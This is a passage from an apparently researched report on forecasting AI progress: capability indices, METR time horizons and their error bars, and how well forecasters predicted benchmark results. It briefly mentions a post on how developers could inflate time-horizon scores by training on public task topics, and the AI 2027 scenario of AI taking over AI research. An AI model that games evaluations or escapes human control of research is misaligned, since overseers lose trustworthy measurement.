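The new pace has since been more accurate. Extended to late October 2026, it gives about 169 points. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. This comparison is approximate because Epoch revises all the scores as it adds results.

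There are two reasons to be careful with the claim that progress nearly doubled in speed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, notes that the method looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be more gradual. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point on the index, like that of an IQ point, comes from the statistical model's assumptions, so ten points at the bottom of the scale and ten at the top may not represent the same amount of progress. Stretching part of the scale would keep the AI models in the same order but change where progress seems to speed up. METR's measure uses a different unit, so the acceleration it shows offers some support for the claim, although that acceleration was smaller and came later.

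### One model above the trend

Google DeepMind keeps its own index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company said that the index had risen at a steady rate and that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which it credited to more compute and more organisational investment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, concludes that AI research and development has not significantly accelerated overall.

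That may be right, but a single model above the trend line could be either a one-off or the start of a faster trend. At the paces estimated above, models on the faster trend would pull ahead of the old one by about 8 points a year. If scores are uncertain by about 3 points, the gap would take four or five months to exceed that uncertainty, and longer if models normally scatter around the line. Outsiders also cannot recalculate an internal index to check how far above the trend Argon was.

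### Abilities that the index does not track

Models with similar index scores can differ widely on particular tasks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page that compares this model with three others from 2025, gives examples. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects, GDPval has tasks from a range of occupations, and ARC-AGI-2 has abstract puzzles. The last column shows the highest score of any model Epoch tracks, which may come from a different model in each row.

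| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 145 | 148 | 151 | 153 | 173 |
| Remote Labor Index | 1% | 2% | – | 1% | 41% |
| GDPval | 23% | 43% | – | 40% | 50% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5% | 14% | 18% | 31% | 96% |

Gemini 3 Pro is 8 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro on the capability index and did far better on the puzzles, but it completed no more of the freelance projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro on the occupational tasks despite a lower index score. Over the next 20 points of the capability index, the best result on freelance work rose from almost nothing to 41%. A forecaster in late 2025 who knew that the capability index would reach 173 would still have had little basis for predicting scores on the Remote Labor Index, because all the scores available then were near zero and had not started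 to rise. Dangerous abilities are hard to forecast for the same reason until some models begin to succeed at them.

Outsiders have a simpler way to anticipate what open-weight models will be able to do, which is to look at closed models. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight models scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. When a closed model shows a new ability to attack computer systems, defenders can therefore expect roughly half a year before an open-weight model can do something similar. This estimate comes from overall cybersecurity scores, so the lag for any one kind of attack could be shorter. Defenders also get the full six months only if someone tests the closed model promptly and publishes the result.

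## METR's time horizon: a steady trend with uncertain levels

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress in human working time rather than in points on a capability index, which mean little outside the index. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model would complete with a 50% success rate. These horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and forecasters often extend the trend to predict when AI agents will be able to do a day's or a month's work. The estimated growth rate has held up fairly well under re-analysis, but the horizon of any one recent model is much less certain.

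### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that took people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 took between a minute and about 30 hours, and ranged from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to fixing a subtle bug in a large software library. The other seven were machine learning research problems that took about eight hours each.

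METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent now gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

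success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. A model with a one-hour 50% horizon would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

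The last step is to plot log₂ h against the release dates of the leading models and fit a straight line. If the line rises by b doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/b months.

A 50% success rate is an average over tasks, many of which a model may complete every time or never. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same tendency across 26 models and METR's current 228 tasks. A model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and estimating the horizon more precisely requires more tasks.

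### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Extending the trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Kwa and colleagues already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), puts it at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 11 if it doubles every seven months and about 100 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

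Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a forecast of about 2.7 hours for February 2026, a year later. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with a 95% interval starting at 5.3 hours. The forecast was too low by about two doublings, although METR had changed some of its tasks in between.

The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation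 design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because nobody can check the answers automatically.

### Why the error bars widen as models improve

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The top of the interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 13 months of progress along the trend line.

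The interval is so wide because the test was running out of tasks the model could not do. To locate the 50% point, METR needs short tasks that a model mostly completes and long tasks that it mostly fails. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. The human times for the longest tasks are also more likely to be estimates, which adds noise.

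Suppose a test has 20 tasks that take a person 12 hours each, and β is 0.6. A model that completes 10 has a success rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 72%. That corresponds to a horizon of 4 to 36 hours. A better model completes 15. Its success rate has a narrower interval, 56% to 94%, but its horizon could be anywhere from 16 to 290 hours, because near the top of the curve, raising the success rate from 90% to 94% takes almost a doubling of the horizon. If a third model completes all 20, the results set no upper limit on its horizon.

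The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test the newest models. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry explains that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

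When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR judged the results, along with a small amount of information from Anthropic, to be consistent with a model roughly on trend. In November, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. An outside measurement is a weaker check on a developer if it depends on what the developer chooses to share.

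Longer tasks help only up to a point. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Cotra points out that most projects lasting months or years can be split among several people, whereas an hour of debugging usually cannot. An agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on software projects of almost any size by dividing them up, and its time horizon would no longer be very informative. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because someone still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

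### Two re-analyses

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. It was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

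In repeated tests that each left out a fifth of the groups of similar tasks, the new curves predicted the left-out results better than a version of METR's method did, under all 12 combinations of scoring rule and task weighting. The improvement came largely from models whose horizons METR had put at 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

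Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, similar to a capability index. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's horizons may therefore be more useful for ranking models by general ability than as literal hours. The relationship between task length and difficulty also may not stay straight beyond the longest tasks in the data. If it flattens again above 30 hours, horizons could jump even if models barely improve, and if it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

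The second re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines the human times, which METR treats as exact. It allows for the small number of attempts behind many of these times, for tasks that nobody completed, and for failed attempts. In one group of 558 human attempts in the original study, only 286 succeeded. If slower people are more likely to give up, averaging only the successful times makes a task look shorter than it is. Accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

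A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because if every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every model's log₂ h is too low by 1.2, which shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Such an error could arise if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If the people who did the 10-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the 10-minute tasks, an apparent rise in the horizon from 10 minutes to 10 hours, a factor of 60, would really be a factor of 120. That adds one doubling to the 5.9 measured over the same period, so the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter.

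The table converts these errors into months of progress at the recent pace and at the older one.

| Uncertainty or error | Factor | Doublings | Months, doubling every 3.6 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, bottom to top of the 95% interval | 12.5 | 3.6 | 13 | 25 |
| All horizons wrong by a factor of ten | 10 | 3.3 | 12 | 23 |
| Systematic error in human times | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 | 8 |
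| Ignoring failed human attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| METR's correction of March 2026 | up to 1.25 | up to 0.3 | up to 1 | up to 2 |

Kwa and colleagues used the same arithmetic to defend long-range forecasts. They argued that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. This is a good argument for a ten-year forecast, but a safety team has to plan in months. Suppose a team wants to know when the horizon will reach one working month, and assumes that it doubles every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If that model's horizon was 12 hours, the date is around the end of March 2027. If it was 66 hours, the date is July 2026, and if it was 5.3 hours, August 2027. A team that needed six months to prepare would have had to start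 between January 2026, before the model came out, and February 2027, depending on which estimate is right.

### The shape of the curve beyond the data

Those dates also depend on the doubling time staying constant. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible models of growth to METR's results. All four matched the past results about equally well but produced very different forecasts.

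METR says an exponential fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped trend because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a reason not to fit an S-curve, but it also means the data provide very little evidence about when growth might slow.

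In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). This gives some support to the earlier estimates, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against treating the two sets of estimates as independent replications, because they have 155 tasks in common.

### Which work the trend covers

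Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. METR does not claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do any eight-hour job or work unsupervised for eight hours.

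The people whose times set the task lengths were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A horizon based on the maintainers' times would be shorter by that factor, a difference equal to 8 to 15 months of progress at the recent pace. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

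Agents also did worse on "messier" tasks, which Kwa and colleagues identified by 16 features, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Progress over time was similar on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. METR later found exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A commenter on Transformer, an AI news site, objects that these other trends are not independent evidence, because many rely on guesses of how long tasks take people and AI companies train heavily for the benchmarks involved.

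In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR itself found only a weak link between the two on video-understanding tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on ordinary computer programs, found a moderate link. Agents struggled with 76% of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, but also with 44% of those that take less than half an hour.

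Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. An extrapolation from capability scores gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models in both sets of figures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

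Part of this gap is expected from METR's caveats, since employees' tasks are messier and draw on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% one. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, and Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Moss estimates the error in METR's 80% horizons at about a factor of ten. A more serious problem for forecasters is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated trend. If that continues, METR's doubling time will be wrong for ordinary company work, not just its horizon levels, but four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish this.

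### From a horizon to a dangerous task

A horizon combines results from many kinds of task, so a safety team cannot use it to determine which kinds a model can do. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long, but there were only six of these and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in hacking. It also argues that a company could raise its models' horizons by training them on such contests, since only 14 tasks covered the range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and the topics of those tasks were public.

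One reply to the post defended the trend by noting that many curves other than the logistic would show the same exponential growth. That answers a doubt about the method, but a rise in the horizon still doesn't show which skills improved. Training a model on hacking would raise its horizon partly through a skill that worries safety teams, and better data processing could raise it just as much. To tell the two apart, a safety team has to look at the results on the cybersecurity tasks, which may include only a handful of successes or failures.

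## How well people have forecast AI progress

Forecasters can weigh several trends instead of relying on a single one like METR's, and they can allow for changes that don't appear in past data, such as a new way of training models. Since 2021, people who have tried this have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, though some of their forecasts were too fast.

A complete forecast has a median, which the result should exceed about half the time, and a range. A 90% range should contain the result about nine times in ten.

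### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Two were MATH and MMLU. The others tested video recognition and recognition of images altered to fool the model.

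| Benchmark | Median for June 2022 | Result | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Result above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Result above it |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Result inside it |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Result inside it |

If the ranges were well calibrated and the four results were independent, the chance of two or more misses would be about 5%. But MATH and MMLU results both depend on language models, so a single advance can push both outside their ranges. If those two forecasts always missed together, the chance would be about 11%. One year of results is therefore only moderate evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

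Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. This may explain the miss on MMLU, but it does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% in 2026, but a model reached that level in 2022.

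Google's Minerva raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the forecast of 12.7%. If Google had published it a day later, that forecast would have been too high instead of too low. The median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, but by then the best models were solving more than 97% of a 500-problem selection from the benchmark.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored the next round, this time including forecasts that Steinhardt had registered in July 2022. The results for June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer, but their median for MMLU was only about 72.5% in July, and the result was far outside their final range.

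Steinhardt had also published the reasoning behind the MATH forecast, a list of possible improvements with a guess at how many points each would add. Steinhardt expected only some of these improvements to happen, but most did. The list didn't account for bigger models usually being trained on more data. This is a good record, but it covers only two forecasts by one person.

### Superforecasters and experts

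Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons from June to October 2022. Thirty-eight of the questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

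| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were closer to one large surprise for the superforecasters than to four separate ones, because all of them came from better language models. Multiplying their four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that treats the results as independent and makes the forecasts look worse than they were. If any model good enough for olympiad gold were certain to do well on the other three tests, the joint probability would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

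The superforecasters overestimated progress in some other fields, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so their success doesn't mean that a trend line would have predicted Minerva. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, so the results are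 little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to believe.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI progress by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the 421 respondents with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) adds later forecasts, scoring 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. In January 2026, Cotra predicted how far METR's time horizon would rise that year.

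| Forecast | Made | For the end of | Median | Stated range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest readers, RE-Bench | Early 2025 | 2025 | 1.1 | – | 1.13 |
| AI Digest readers, SWE-Bench Verified | Early 2025 | 2025 | 88% | – | 80.9% |
| AI Digest readers, Cybench | Early 2025 | 2025 | 62% | – | 82% |
| AI Digest readers, OSWorld (computer use) | Early 2025 | 2025 | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| AI Digest readers, FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Early 2025 | 2025 | 40% | – | 40.7% |
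| AI Digest readers, yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Early 2025 | 2025 | $16 billion | – | $30.4 billion |
| Todd, FrontierMath | August 2025 or later | 2026 | 32% | Result above it | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | August 2025 or later | 2026 | 23% | Result above it | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Todd, 80% time horizon | August 2025 or later | 2026 | 6 hours | About 5 to 9 hours | On track in October 2026 |
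| Cotra, 50% time horizon | January 2026 | 2026 | 24 hours | About 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | Not settled; over 100 hours on Cotra's March estimate |

AI Digest's readers made forecasts that were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The formulas of Pimpale and colleagues had also given forecasts that were too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on Cybench. Some readers had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

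The revenue forecast was off by almost half. It started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many readers also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

The people who forecast FrontierMath almost exactly did worse on the questions closest to safety. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in three areas. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many readers had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings went up. The mean squared error of those probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than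 the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three answers are too few to judge anyone's skill.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something within six months, a good guess was that it would take six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

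Todd made formal forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The 32% forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most of the panel's estimates, but AI Digest's readers had predicted 40% for a date one year earlier. Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. It was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that on an exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

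The largest surprise was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a related question to 277 experts in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

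The experts' 60% probability covers every year up to 2040, so a valid solution in 2026 would be consistent with it but would count heavily against a median of 2054. A forecast can also have the right idea and still be wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025.

### A range that lasted seven weeks

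Cotra had come third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters. In mid-January 2026, the best measured model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent, faster pace continued. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

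If Cotra's January forecast was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its stated percentiles imply a chance of less than 1% that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. The middle of the forecast was too low, and the range was also narrow. Its top was 2.7 times its bottom, while METR's 95% interval for a single existing model spanned a factor of 12.5. Measurement error alone probably doesn't explain why the forecast was too low. Starting from the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 40 hours by the end of December, which is the top of Cotra's range.

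The forecast may never get a final score, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons that long. Cotra revisited ten other January predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), written about five months before the year's end. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of theorems, Cotra thought this prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous after checking.

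### A scenario that was too fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the story, compared its numerical predictions with what happened. They estimated in February that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July that it was closer to 75%. A year of progress in the story would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

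The single figure hides a wide spread:

- The story had SWE-Bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best score was 74.5%, a fifth of the expected gain.
- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- A $500 billion valuation came in October 2025, four months late.
- AI sped up research at the companies less than predicted, mainly because the authors now think they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.
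- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' intended curve but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published by mistake.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider these figures a worse guide. The story also depicted the course of events its authors thought single most likely, which was earlier than their median, and it gave no range to check events against.

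### Wrong medians and narrow ranges

The tournament produced probabilities rather than ranges, but we can use them to check whether a result fell outside a group's range. A result lies outside a group's 90% range if the group gave less than a 5% chance of a result at least that good, and outside its 80% range if the group gave less than 10%. The count by this method is as follows.

| Forecasts | Range | Results outside it | Expected with good ranges |
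|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, June 2022 | 90% | 2 of 4 | 0.4 |
| Hypermind, June 2023 | 90% | 1 of 2 | 0.2 |
| Steinhardt and Metaculus, June 2023 | 90% | 0 of 4 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 90% | 1 of 4 | 0.4 |
| Experts, tournament | 90% | 0 of 4 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 80% | 3 of 4 | 0.8 |
| Experts, tournament | 80% | 1 of 4 | 0.8 |

For the 90% ranges, that makes four misses in 18, about twice the expected number. Todd's ranges missed two of five results, although two of the other three were still unresolved in October. These numbers are small, and MATH and MMLU account for most of them, so they can't support a precise estimate of how overconfident forecasters are.

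In every miss in the table, progress was faster than the forecast range allowed, which suggests that the medians were too low. If the medians had been right and the ranges merely too narrow, some results should have fallen below the range. Wider ranges would have helped, but they would have had to extend much higher.

The tournament's experts clearly made the opposite mistake, giving too narrow a range, when they forecast the MATH score for 2024. Their median was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, while Steinhardt's were 80.7% and 97.5%. A well-calibrated forecast leaves a 5% chance of a result above its 95th percentile. A year later, with more information, the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. Steinhardt attributes the difference to practice, since most new forecasters underestimate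 how wide a range has to be.

### From floor to ceiling in one forecasting period

The best score on a benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve over time, much as accuracy does when loss falls. Forecasters can account for this by using the log-odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. In the invented example below, the score starts at 5% and its log-odds rise at a constant rate.

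| Months | Score, gaining 4 a year | Score, gaining 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 28% | 13% |
| 12 | 74% | 28% |
| 18 | 96% | 51% |
| 24 | 99% | 74% |

In the faster case, the model goes from solving almost none of the test to solving almost all of it in 18 months, even though the underlying rate of progress stays constant. A forecaster who is unsure which of the two rates is right needs a range of 28% to 74% for month 12. The range is narrower for month 24, because by then the faster model has almost no problems left to solve.

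FrontierMath scores followed roughly this course. The best score rose from 2% when AI Digest ran its survey to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds. Nine more months at that rate would have brought it to about 90% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual 94% and far above 32%.

That calculation has the benefit of hindsight, and its result depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score to 24% when some readers answered the survey. If the calculation starts from 24% instead of 2%, the gain over 2025 is only 0.8 in log-odds, and the same method gives about 55% for September 2026. Using log-odds accounts for the curve's shape, but the forecaster still has to know the rate of progress.

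### Which questions people ask

Most of these forecasting questions concern tests that a program can score, and AI companies train their models to do well on such tests. Progress on them is probably faster than on the average task people want AI to do. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems are clean and give quick feedback, unlike real research on a codebase with millions of lines, so AI could match human experts on them without being able to do that research.

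Forecasts about topics other than benchmarks sometimes overestimated the pace of change. AI Digest's readers expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. In the first round, Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on altered images but greatly underestimated progress on the language benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judged mostly false.

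Customers paid nearly twice as much for AI in 2025 as a group of unusually bullish forecasters expected, which is hard to explain if benchmarks simply exaggerate AI progress. The share of work tasks done with AI help was also higher than most of the expert panel predicted for the end of 2025, at 5.7% against 4%.

The choice of forecasters matters too. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at everything by 2030, so their good results on benchmarks may partly reflect a group that expected fast progress in a year when progress was fast. But respondents who expected this to happen later did about as well as the rest. Steinhardt suspected that the experts willing to write down a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right, and that they may also think harder when doing so than they would in a hallway conversation.

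### Language models as forecasters

AI systems have become good general forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Two papers from late 2026 tested language models on questions more closely related to AI progress.

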